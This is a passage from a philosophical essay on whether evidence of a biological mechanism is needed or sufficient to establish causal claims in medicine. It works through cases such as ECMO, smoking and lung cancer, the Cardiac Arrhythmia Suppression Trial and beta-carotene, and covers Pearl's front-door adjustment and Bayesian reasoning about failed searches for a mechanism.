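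IARC is an unusual case, though, because its evidence about humans comes mainly from observational studies. Researchers can't ethically expose people to a suspected carcinogen to see what happens. Large randomised drug trials should satisfy the first condition much more often. So the reply shows that separate evidence of mechanism is often useful when researchers can't experiment on people, but it doesn't show that such evidence is normally necessary throughout medicine.

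The third step does require something that comparing patients cannot supply. If well-confirmed science rules out any mechanism, as with prayers said years after the patients had left hospital, a positive trial is not enough. To that extent, the thesis requires more than the black box stance does, even when trials are excellent.

### Evidence of mechanism where trials were missing

The thesis matters most in practice when the evidence about patients is good but incomplete. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that asks doctors to base decisions on the best current research, usually ranks types of study in a hierarchy. One teaching hierarchy that Williamson reproduces places animal and test-tube research below "opinions". The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 hierarchy puts reasoning from mechanisms at the lowest level. Williamson and others instead want reviewers to assess evidence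 of mechanism alongside clinical studies, an approach they call EBM+.

IARC's assessment of aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, shows how evidence of a mechanism can change a verdict. In 2002 IARC had observational evidence that the herbs cause cancer in people. But herbs contain many substances, and the evidence that this acid was responsible was "limited", so IARC did not treat it as an established cause. When IARC reassessed the acid some years later, it found little new observational evidence about people, but research on the mechanism had advanced much further, and IARC now described that evidence as "strong". Williamson reports that IARC then accepted that the acid causes cancer.

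This is good evidence that studies of mechanism can complete a case, because they were the main thing that had changed, but not that only they could have completed this one. If researchers had found people who took the acid without the rest of the herb, they might have reached the same conclusion by comparing cancer rates.

A more troubling example is the treatment of newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, whose lungs are too immature to put enough oxygen into the blood. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. Williamson cites observational studies from 1982 which suggested that ECMO raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. This evidence did not meet the usual standards of evidence-based medicine, and researchers began a randomised trial. The first baby assigned to the comparison group died, and no more babies joined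 that group. At least five more trials followed, and babies in their comparison groups died too.

Confounding would have had to be extreme to produce such a large difference. Suppose that ECMO did nothing, and that 90% of babies with mild disease survived but only 10% of those with severe disease. To get survival rates of 80% with ECMO and 20% without it, seven-eighths of the treated babies would have to be mild cases, compared with one-eighth of the untreated. Doctors would probably have noticed that imbalance. They also understood why ECMO should work, since it supplied the oxygen that the lungs could not.

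Williamson, following Worrall, concludes that the trials were not needed to establish that ECMO works, though they made the conclusion more certain. This reasoning runs in the opposite direction from the inference by elimination. Researchers already know the mechanism and know that it could produce an effect of about the size the observational studies find, which gives them grounds to believe that the correlation is genuine. Parachutes are an extreme case. No proper trial has compared jumping with and without one, but people know how parachutes slow a fall and have seen what happens to those who fall without them.

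The ECMO case doesn't show how much knowledge of the mechanism mattered, because the effect was so large. Some supporters of evidence-based medicine agree that very large effects can make randomised trials unnecessary, and a black-box epidemiologist could argue from the survival figures alone that ECMO didn't need one. If survival had risen only from 50% to 60%, a modest difference in how ill the patients were could have explained it. Knowing how the machine worked would still have been a good reason to expect some benefit, but the case for a trial would have been stronger.

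### Smoking and lung cancer

The link between smoking and lung cancer is a harder test for the thesis, because many people think epidemiologists established it before anyone had established the mechanism. By the mid-1960s, studies that followed people over time had found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. No one had randomly assigned people to smoke, so a confounder remained possible. Some inherited trait, for instance, might have made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

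In a 1962 report, Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. According to Wilde, it decided that the evidence as a whole fitted better with smoking being "a cause, in the ordinary sense, of lung cancer". It suggested educational campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public places. By 1976, when Doll and Peto also claimed to have established the link, scientists knew that cigarette smoke contained many chemicals, that some of these probably reached regular smokers' lungs, and that certain chemicals could start tumours. They had not confirmed the particular route from smoke to lung cancer.

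Wilde counts Broadbent among those who think this case refutes the thesis. Donald Gillies, who supports a version of the thesis, agrees that Doll and Peto were justified in 1976 even though the mechanism was "only plausible rather than confirmed".

A defender of the original thesis can reply in two ways. One is to deny that anyone had established the causal claim by then. Wilde answers that the College's proposals would have been out of place unless the claim had been established, since mistaken public health measures cost money and damage trust. This is not very convincing, because an educational campaign costs little compared with an epidemic of lung cancer and so could make sense as a precaution. The College also considered a common cause and rejected it, which is better evidence that it regarded the question as settled, though it could have been wrong to do so.

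The other reply is that the studies had established that some mechanism existed, even though nobody could describe it fully. Wilde doubts this because epidemiological studies provide very little evidence about a mechanism's details. But the thesis doesn't require the details. If the studies were good enough to rule out chance, bias and confounding, it is hard to see why they would leave any doubt that a mechanism existed. Wilde admits that neither answer is completely convincing, and claims only that the counterexample is plausible.

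Gillies responds to the case by weakening the thesis. Researchers must still establish a correlation, but the mechanism only has to be plausible. By this he means that general background knowledge confirms it, even if nobody has tested it specifically. The smoking case meets this requirement because of what scientists knew about smoke and carcinogens. The requirement rules out a good story that existing knowledge doesn't support, which matters if people can nearly always invent a plausible-sounding mechanism, as critics have said about the social sciences. But because it depends on existing knowledge, even the weaker thesis could have counted against Semmelweis, whose critics thought his mechanism conflicted with what they knew.

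### Wilde's dilemma

Wilde argues that supporters of the thesis face a dilemma. If they keep the strong version, which requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, they have to deny what seems to have happened with smoking. If they adopt Gillies's version, they lose the argument from explanation that gave them a reason to care about mechanisms.

The second difficulty comes from combining three claims:

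- A causal claim implies that a mechanism exists.
- Anyone who has established a claim has also established whatever it implies.
- Researchers can establish a causal claim when the existence of a mechanism is only plausible.

These can't all be true. The weak thesis includes the last, so its supporters have to give up one of the others. Wilde treats the claim about implication as part of what "establish" means here, which leaves the claim linking causes and mechanisms as the one to give up. But if a causal claim can be true and explain things without any mechanism, there seems little reason to insist on even a plausible one.

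Wilde's solution is to apply the two theses at different stages. The weak thesis describes what researchers need before they accept that smoking causes cancer, which is evidence that makes a mechanism plausible. The strong thesis describes the result. Once they have established that smoking causes cancer, they have thereby established that a mechanism exists, because the causal claim implies it.

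Wilde explains where the extra evidence for the mechanism comes from by comparing it with ordinary knowledge from samples. Someone who has examined many emeralds may come to know that all emeralds are green, even though the sample did not guarantee it, and can then use that fact as evidence for other things. Similarly, if epidemiologists come to know that smoking causes cancer, they can infer that something in smoke or in the act of smoking leads to the disease.

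This solution is consistent, but it gives Broadbent much of what he wanted. The strong thesis no longer requires researchers to do anything before they accept a causal claim. Wilde acknowledges this drawback, which is why the solution also needs the weak thesis for some practical guidance.

There may be a simpler way to avoid the dilemma. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, discusses a 2023 book in which Williamson and Yafeng Shan define an established claim much as Williamson did before, by high confidence that it is true and will stand up to new evidence. Now suppose that causal claims do imply mechanisms. Every situation in which smoking causes cancer is then a situation in which some mechanism links them, so the mechanism must be at least as probable as the causal claim:

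P(some mechanism links smoking and cancer) ≥ P(smoking causes cancer)

If the evidence makes it 99% likely that smoking causes lung cancer, it must be at least 99% likely that there is a mechanism. Later evidence that cast serious doubt on the existence of any mechanism would cast at least as much doubt on the causal claim. So when researchers have established a cause, the existence of a mechanism can't be merely plausible.

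Once a cause is established, only a particular mechanism can still be merely plausible. In 1976, scientists could have been very confident that smoking somehow led to cancer but much less confident that specific chemicals did it by a specific route. Gillies's description of the case fits this distinction well. If that description is right, smoking is a counterexample to the rule that investigators must identify the mechanism, but not to the rule that they must establish that one exists. The second rule then adds nothing to the requirement to establish the cause.

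Wilde objects to Shan and Williamson's definition for a different reason. It allows researchers to establish something false, and some philosophers think a false claim can never be evidence. They might prefer to say that a claim is established only if it follows from what someone knows. But this doesn't help to separate causes from mechanisms. If causes imply mechanisms and someone knows that smoking causes cancer, the existence of a mechanism follows from what they know.

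### Are both kinds of evidence necessary?

Even if the thesis adds little as a condition on what researchers must conclude, it may still be useful advice about which studies they should read. Shan and Williamson's Evidential Pluralism keeps the two conclusions of the original thesis and adds that anyone assessing a causal claim should normally examine both studies of association and studies of mechanism, where available.

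They also state that researchers need to consider the whole "mechanism complex", including anything that might cancel the effect, and not just find one working mechanism. Beta blockers given around the time of surgery, for example, prevented some heart attacks but raised the overall risk of death.

A more permissive view is that either kind of evidence may sometimes be enough. Fiorentino and Dammann partly accept this in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, agreeing that association and mechanism together are often sufficient to establish a cause but denying that both are necessary. They argue that epidemiologists can contribute to public health without knowing the biological steps that lead to a disease, as when they advise people to stop smoking. They still want doctors to make more use of evidence about mechanisms, and think a causal claim is stronger when a plausible mechanism can explain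 it.

The permissive view is easier to accept for studies of association than for studies of mechanism. Large, well-run trials can together rule out the other explanations in Williamson's table, but an account of how a drug affects one part of the body can't by itself rule out that something else cancels the benefit. Williamson therefore takes the thesis to be supported by cases in which doctors relied on a mechanism alone and were wrong.

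Researchers may also have good reasons to study mechanisms that have nothing to do with establishing causes. *Evidential pluralism, epistemic causality and mixed methods research* (2025) agrees that Evidential Pluralism gives researchers a reason to combine methods, but argues that the aim of explanation gives them an equally strong one. A researcher who already knows that smoking causes cancer may still want to know how it does so.

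### Does evidence of mechanism invite bias?

Some critics think that giving mechanisms more weight would make medical decisions worse. Explanations of how a treatment works are usually incomplete but can seem complete, so experts may trust them too much. Assessing them also takes judgement. If a regulator had to decide whether a mechanism was convincing, as well as checking the trials, companies would have more opportunities to influence it than if it simply approved any drug with two positive randomised trials.

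Howick and the philosopher Bennett Holman both worry that EBM+ ignores the pharmaceutical industry's financial interest in getting drugs approved. Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, illustrates the danger. The US Food and Drug Administration gave it accelerated approval based largely on evidence of mechanism that seems to have been weak, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) reply on behalf of Evidential Pluralism that it makes no sense to rank "mechanistic studies" below randomised trials, because a randomised trial can itself be a study of mechanism. Reviewers can check each study for bias according to its design, whatever they are using it to show. Different designs also tend to go wrong in different ways, so if a laboratory experiment, a survey and a trial all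 support the same conclusion, a shared bias is less likely to explain the agreement.

They also say that Evidential Pluralism sets a higher standard for judging that a treatment works, because reviewers must be highly confident that further research will not significantly weaken their confidence in that judgement. But how high the standard is depends largely on what reviewers accept as grounds for that confidence. Williamson used evidence of mechanism to argue that doctors could do without randomised trials of ECMO. A company with a weak trial would like to make the same argument, and if reviewers accept less evidence from patients because of a mechanism, they lower the standard for that evidence.

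Jones and colleagues give IARC as an example of how to limit discretion. IARC invites anyone to submit relevant studies. Separate groups of experts then assess the evidence from humans, from animals and about mechanisms, and a fixed table turns their three judgements into a classification. For instance, limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of mechanism put a substance in the highest category, "carcinogenic to humans". Sufficient evidence in humans is enough by itself to put a substance in that category. Jones and colleagues reconcile this with their theory by saying that epidemiological studies can also show that a mechanism exists. Permanent staff help the experts apply terms such as "limited" consistently, and the public and industry can observe the proceedings.

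These procedures answer part of the objection, because they make it harder for an expert to give a favourite type of evidence extra weight. Experts still have to judge whether evidence is "strong" or "limited". The procedures also suit an agency with time and money better than a doctor reading a few papers.

Jones and colleagues' main worked example is Trofimov and Williamson's 2025 review of laws requiring face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The proposed mechanism was that the laws made more people wear masks, which reduced transmission. One study found that local laws were associated with a threefold increase in mask wearing. An influential review of 18 randomised trials had found that masks made little or no difference to transmission, but Trofimov and Williamson judged it inconclusive. Most of the trials took place before the pandemic and tested whether masks protected the wearer,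 not other people. After also considering observational studies and experiments, Trofimov and Williamson concluded that the laws reduced infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

They may be right, but the example is weak evidence that the method resists bias. Williamson helped create the theory that the review was meant to illustrate. Jones and colleagues call the review a proof of concept and acknowledge that it used neither a systematic search nor formal tools for measuring bias. Many of the observational studies also did not separate the effect of masks from that of other public health measures, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among studies with unrelated faults. A better test would give the same question to several independent panels, some using Evidential Pluralism and some using the usual hierarchy, and compare how often the panels using each method agreed with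 one another and how well their verdicts matched later evidence.

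## Is knowing a mechanism enough to establish a cause?

One argument that knowing a mechanism is enough to establish a cause is that anyone who shows how smoking actually causes lung cancer has also shown that it does. This argument seldom settles causal questions in medicine, because research usually finds only a way in which one thing could cause another.

Knowing a mechanism from laboratory work alone is rarely enough to establish a cause. Suppose a drug relaxes strips of artery in a dish, and relaxed arteries should lead to fewer heart attacks. Researchers still have to find out whether the drug relaxes patients' arteries enough, whether those patients then have fewer heart attacks, and whether the relaxed arteries are the reason. By the time they know all this, they have probably compared treated patients with untreated ones, which is the evidence a black-box epidemiologist would have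 asked for.

### Opposing paths

A researcher can also identify a real mechanism and still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose that 10 of 100 heart patients would die within a year without treatment. A drug prevents 2 of these deaths by steadying the heartbeat but causes 5 others by triggering strokes. A researcher who understood the effect on the heartbeat perfectly, but didn't know about the strokes, would expect 8 deaths. Instead, 13 patients die, 3 more than without the drug.

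The mechanism in this example proves that the drug prevents some deaths, but not that fewer patients die overall, which is what someone deciding whether to take it wants to know. Discovering that the drug can also cause strokes would not settle the matter either. If strokes killed 1 patient instead of 5, the drug would be worth taking, so researchers need to know every route by which the drug acts and the size of each effect. They can't always add the effects together because, as Howick points out, the routes may not be independent. He also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition doctors prescribe them for.

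A randomised trial avoids these difficulties by counting deaths from any cause, so it doesn't require a list of routes. It would need far more than 200 patients to distinguish a difference of 3 per 100 from chance.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of this kind of reasoning involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) quotes Howick's account of why doctors wanted to suppress these beats. They can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical state that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Large studies had linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Several drugs reduced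 the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, were in wide use by the spring of 1989. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes the institute's large trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987. Patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder, and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those who tolerated a drug and whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they received.

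The expected mechanism was that the drug would reduce extra beats, which would prevent fibrillation and therefore death. The investigators had used the trial run to confirm the first link, randomising only patients in whom a drug had reduced the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989 passed this test.

The same report gives the deaths after an average of ten months: 56 among 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, and 22 among 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, was slightly larger:

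| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs therefore led to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, in less than a year. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators went on testing a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. They stopped that study early too, because too many patients died of heart disease in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

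These deaths do not show which part of the reasoning was wrong. Extra beats might be only a sign of a badly damaged heart, so that removing them does no good. Or removing them might have saved some patients while the drugs killed more in another way. When the final results came out, the investigators still did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that cardiologists now find plausible. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart, and in muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. Doctors were right to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients in 1989 without knowing this, so the trial also counts against the claim that establishing a cause requires knowing its mechanism.

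Howick uses the case to show that reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable when researchers understand the body only partly. Bennett Holman objects that this leaves out how doctors came to trust the mechanism. In Holman's account, which Leefmann retells, Bernard Lown was a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, but even he thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether companies had to show that their drugs prevented deaths or only that they reduced extra beats. Industry-friendly speakers dominated, the chairman kept critics from debating the theory, and the agency accepted extra beats as the measure despite its own staff's doubts. The companies then marketed the drugs heavily.

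Holman's history is a good reason not to treat the episode as a fair test of what careful experts can infer from a mechanism, because the experts disagreed and companies with money at stake made the theory look more settled than it was. But the disagreement also supports Howick in one respect, because knowledge of the heart in the mid-1980s was compatible with both the hopeful and sceptical views, and deciding between them required counting deaths.

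### Beta-carotene and radical mastectomy

Associations and a plausible mechanism both pointed the wrong way on beta-carotene, an orange pigment in fruit and vegetables that the body can turn into vitamin A. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (Omenn and Barnhart, 1996) describes earlier evidence that people who ate more fruit and vegetables had lower rates of lung cancer, as did people with more beta-carotene in their blood. The pigment is also an antioxidant, meaning that it can neutralise certain reactive molecules that damage cells, so it seemed reasonable that it might prevent cancer.

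*Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A* reports a randomised trial that gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers a placebo or a daily combination of 30 milligrams of beta-carotene and 25,000 units of vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial 21 months early. The people taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancers than those taking the placebo. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Beta Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial* (2010), their risk of dying from lung cancer was 46% higher (95% confidence interval 7% to 100%) and their risk of dying from any cause was 17% higher (3% to 33%).

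Omenn and Barnhart found these results highly consistent with those of a trial of beta-carotene in 29,133 male smokers in Finland, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, now recommends against taking beta-carotene supplements to prevent cancer or cardiovascular disease (*Vitamin, Mineral, and Multivitamin Supplementation to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer*, 2022).

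The claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer met neither requirement of the Russo-Williamson thesis, though someone applying the thesis carelessly might have thought it met both. People who eat a lot of vegetables differ from other people in many ways, and no one had shown that beta-carotene's antioxidant effect prevented cancer in smokers.

Radical mastectomy, an operation for breast cancer, rested on a simpler mistake. Surgeons removed the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, reasoning that the more tissue they took, the less likely the cancer was to return. This would make sense if the disease spread outwards from the tumour in an orderly way, but a larger operation on the chest can't reach cancer cells that have already travelled elsewhere in the body. Doctors preferred the radical operation for decades, until trials comparing it with less drastic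 surgery showed that the theory was wrong. The theory's appeal had made such trials seem less urgent, even though the operation did patients obvious and permanent harm.

### Howick's conditions for trusting a mechanism

Howick does not conclude from such failures that doctors should ignore mechanisms. He first separates a mechanism from reasoning about it. A true description of how the heart pumps is not evidence that a drug works. It becomes evidence only as part of an argument that leads, step by step, from the treatment to something patients care about, such as living longer or feeling better. Howick thinks this argument can support a claim about a treatment's effects if it meets two conditions:

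1. Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, and have established how these mechanisms behave when someone intervenes on them.
2. The argument explicitly allows for the fact that the mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

The first condition would have excluded the heart drugs, because nobody had established how using a drug to remove the extra beats affected deaths. The second is meant to deal with opposing paths.

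Howick's example of an argument that passes is radiotherapy for large goitres, which are swellings of the thyroid gland. A large goitre can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Good evidence shows that radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Clinical studies had found no severe side effects and no patients for whom the treatment had the opposite effect. Howick concludes that doctors could know that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe, at least in the longer term, though it can make the thyroid swell at first. Researchers ran a trial anyway, in which breathing improved, and Howick questions whether it was ethical.

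The example is convincing, but most of the evidence came from comparative studies of patients, which had already shown that the treatment shrinks goitres and is reasonably safe. Reasoning from the mechanism covered only the last step, from a wider windpipe to easier breathing, which is about as secure as any step in medicine. So the case shows that a mechanism can extend what trials have found, and that doctors don't always need a new trial for each outcome, but not that they could have done without trials altogether.

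Howick's first condition, that knowledge of the mechanism must be "not incomplete", is also hard to apply. A strict reading would rule out reasoning about pills, because he himself finds gaps in what biochemists know about metabolism. A looser reading would require only that there be no obvious gaps, but the doctors who prescribed flecainide might have thought they met that standard. The goitre case differed because there was separate evidence that the treatment did little harm by any route, known or unknown, and only observation of patients could provide that evidence.

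### Stomach ulcers

Researchers who know a correct mechanism, with no opposing path, may still focus on an unhelpful cause. Broadbent gives the example of stomach ulcers in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*. Researchers had documented how hydrochloric acid damages the stomach lining, and they were right that acid causes ulcers. But the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the reason many patients have them. Broadbent says the bacteria lead to excess acid, which damages the lining. This is a simplification, because the bacteria also harm the lining directly, but acid plays a part on either account.

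Learning more about the acid did not lead anyone to the bacteria. It may have delayed their discovery, because scientists thought nothing could live in the acidic stomach and doubted researchers who proposed an infection. Then someone happened to notice unfamiliar bacteria in ulcer patients. Observational studies and laboratory work followed, and one of the discoverers, Barry Marshall, drank a solution of the bacteria, developed an inflamed stomach, and recovered after taking antibiotics.

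Anyone who inferred from the mechanism that acid causes ulcers had a warranted and true belief, so this is not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, and Broadbent does not offer it as one. But every effect has many causes, and most are of little use to anyone. Broadbent notes that oxygen is a cause of every car crash, since neither engines nor drivers work without it, but no road safety campaign would try to control the oxygen supply. Acid was a much better target than oxygen, because drugs that reduce acid help ulcers heal, but antibiotics can remove the reason many ulcers come back. A doctor who thought the acid mechanism fully explained the disease had less reason to look for such a treatment.

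### When researchers know the whole path

Knowing a mechanism supports a causal claim most when researchers know the entire path from cause to effect and can measure a point on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved in the 1990s that they can then sometimes calculate the size of an effect from observational data alone, even when an unmeasured confounder distorts the comparison. This method is called front-door adjustment.

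An invented example based on smoking shows how it works. Suppose that an inherited trait makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get lung cancer, and that no one can measure it. Suppose too that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. Half of the population smokes. Tar builds up in 90% of smokers and, from other sources, in 10% of non-smokers. Researchers observe these rates of lung cancer:

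| | Tar in the lungs | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 31% | 21% |
| Non-smokers | 19% | 9% |

Overall, 30% of smokers get cancer, compared with 10% of non-smokers. Some of this gap of 20 percentage points must come from the trait, but researchers can't compare people with the same trait because they don't know who has it. Pearl's formula lets them use the tar instead. With X for smoking, M for tar and Y for cancer, it is:

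P(Y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × [ Σₓ′ P(Y | m, x′) × P(x′) ]

- P(Y | do(x)) is the probability of cancer if someone made everybody smoke, or made everybody abstain. It can differ from P(Y | x), the rate among people who chose to smoke or abstain.
- P(m | x) is the share of people with smoking status x who have tar, or who do not.
- P(Y | m, x′) is the cancer rate in one cell of the table.
- P(x′) is the share of the whole population with smoking status x′. The dash shows that this part covers both smokers and non-smokers, whichever status x the question is about.
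- Each Σ is an instruction to add up the results, first over smoking status and then over tar.

The part in square brackets gives the effect of tar on cancer. A simple comparison of people with and without tar would mislead, because most people with tar are smokers and smokers are more likely to have the trait. Comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers removes this problem, and tar adds 10 percentage points to the cancer rate in each group. If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be the average of 31% and 19%, which is 25%. If no one did, it would be the average of 21% and 9%, which is 15%.

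The rest of the formula brings in the effect of smoking on tar, which the trait does not distort:

- if everyone smoked: 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15% = 24%
- if no one smoked: 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%

Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 8 points, and the trait accounts for the other 12 points of the observed gap. This is the right answer for the invented population, in which 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the trait and it adds 20 points to their risk, a difference of 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12 points between the groups.

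The method identifies the effect, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer, when three conditions hold:

1. Smoking affects cancer only through tar.
2. Nothing unmeasured affects both smoking and tar.
3. Nothing unmeasured affects both tar and cancer, once researchers hold smoking fixed.

The data must also include some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, or there would be nothing to compare.

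If the first condition fails, the method can run into the problem of opposing paths. Suppose smoking also added 6 points to the risk by some route that didn't involve tar. The true effect would be 14 points, but the formula would still give 8. Researchers who applied the method to the imaginary heart drug and measured only the heartbeat would likewise find the 2 deaths the drug prevents and miss the 5 it causes.

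Front-door adjustment is still the best case for the claim that knowing a mechanism is enough, because that knowledge lets researchers estimate an effect without random assignment or a measurement of the confounder. They also need evidence of association, since they estimate every quantity on the right-hand side of the formula by counting people. And they have to know that there is only one route from cause to effect, which is much harder to establish than that a route exists. Real tobacco smoke contains many harmful chemicals, so even the textbook example would probably fail the first condition.

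### Useful, essential or harmful

Kincaid (2021) argues in *Mechanisms, good and bad* that whether information about a mechanism helps depends on how the variables are connected and how researchers use that information. Kincaid makes the case with causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. He writes mainly about the social sciences and leaves open whether the argument also holds in medicine.

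Kincaid's example of a useful mechanism is an intermediate step that makes confounding harder to believe. If smoking is correlated with tar, and tar with cancer, anyone who blames a hidden common cause has more correlations to explain. But tar would be correlated with cancer even if the inherited trait were the only reason smokers got more cancer, because smokers have more tar. The useful evidence is that, even among smokers, people with tar get more cancer than people without it, as in the table above. The trait can't explain this difference unless it also affects who accumulates tar.

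Some knowledge of the mechanism can be essential. Social scientists often try to remove confounding by holding many other variables fixed in a statistical model. Kincaid points out that they then need to know that none of those variables lies on the path between cause and effect, even if they do not know what the mechanism is.

Controlling for a variable that carries a cause's effect can hide that effect. Suppose the smoking example had no inherited trait, and 15% of people with tar got cancer, compared with 5% of people without it. The overall rate is 14% among smokers and 6% among non-smokers, and smoking causes the entire 8-point difference. If a researcher who worries about confounding controls for tar, the difference disappears, because smokers and non-smokers with tar have the same 15% rate, and those without tar have the same 5% rate. The researcher may then conclude that smoking is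 harmless. Front-door adjustment also uses measurements of tar, but it gets the correct answer because it follows the effect of smoking through tar instead of holding tar fixed.

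## When does the lack of a known mechanism count against a causal claim?

People who say that a causal claim has "no known mechanism" may mean that nobody has looked for one properly, perhaps because the claim is new or the right tools don't exist. In that case, the lack of a known mechanism is hardly evidence against the claim. They may instead mean that capable researchers have searched thoroughly and found nothing, which can be strong evidence against it. Or they may mean that no mechanism could exist if established science is right. A good reason to think that no mechanism is possible can outweigh a well-run trial.

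In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, Broadbent calls the inference from no known mechanism to no mechanism "a tricky one". He suggests that people make it too readily because they tend to doubt that something could work when they have no idea how it could.

### When a search finds nothing

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a failed search should count. Suppose that before anyone looks, there is a 50% chance that some mechanism links A and B. Let d be the chance that a search finds the mechanism if there is one, and assume for now that searches never report a mechanism that isn't there. A search can fail because researchers miss a real mechanism, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − d), or because there is nothing to find, which has probability 0.5. After a failed search, the probability that a mechanism exists is therefore:

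0.5(1 − d) / [0.5(1 − d) + 0.5] = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If d is 0.1, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only from 50% to about 47%. If d is 0.9, the probability falls to about 9%, because the search would probably have found a mechanism if there were one.

Failure to find a mechanism counts against a causal claim only if people have searched in ways that could have found it. If a claim starts with a 50% probability, ten failed independent searches, each with a 10% chance of finding the mechanism if it exists, would lower that to about 26%. But researchers in the same period tend to use the same methods, so if one misses the mechanism, the others probably will too. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, gives the example of arsenic, which undoubtedly caused skin cancer in people although no one had been able to show this effect in any other animal. If other animals respond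 differently, repeating the experiment on more of them would have added very little evidence against the claim.

The result also depends on how good the evidence was before the search. Hill describes about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when he would have expected one from national death rates, and another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when he would have expected less than one. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and the extra cancers occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery changed some of its methods in 1923, and no one who started work after that year had developed cancer of the nose.

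Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and animal experiments had given no clue until shortly before Hill wrote. He still doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept that there was a grave industrial hazard. Someone who was 99% sure of the hazard, and so at least 99% sure that some mechanism existed, would still be about 91% sure of the hazard after a failed search with d = 0.9. With d = 0.1, their confidence would hardly change.

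Researchers also sometimes report a mechanism when there is none. Let f be the chance of this. Starting again from 50%, the probability after a failed search becomes (1 − d) / [(1 − d) + (1 − f)]. With d = 0.9, it is 9% if f is 0, 17% if f is 0.5, and 50% if f is also 0.9. In the last case the search leaves the probability unchanged, because researchers were equally likely to report a mechanism whether or not one existed.

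False finds also make a reported mechanism weaker evidence that one exists. If f is 0 and researchers report a mechanism, there must be one. If f is 0.5 and d is 0.9, their report raises the probability that there is one only from 50% to 64%. How high f is depends on what counts as finding a mechanism. It will be high if researchers only have to suggest a plausible route from cause to effect, and much lower if they have to measure each step in patients.

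### When established science leaves no room

The calculation is different when there is a positive trial but well-tested science gives strong reasons to think the treatment can't work. Suppose the trial had an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the treatment works, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the treatment works, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 16.

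For an ordinary new drug with a 10% chance of working, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, or a probability of about 64%. For a treatment with a one-in-a-million chance, the same result raises the probability to about 16 in a million. Even if the two trials were identical in size and quality, it would be reasonable to take the first result seriously and assume the second was a fluke.

Enough evidence can overcome a tiny starting probability. Five successful trials in a row would multiply the odds by 16⁵, or just over a million, and make even the one-in-a-million treatment slightly more likely than not to work. But this assumes that chance is the only source of error. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that fraud, or a fault common to all the trials, would produce positive results regardless. Then a run of successes, however long, is at most about a thousand times likelier if the treatment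 works than if it doesn't, and the probability that it works can't rise above about one in a thousand. Critics would need to see the result from other teams, using methods that don't share the fault.

### Prayer for patients who had already left hospital

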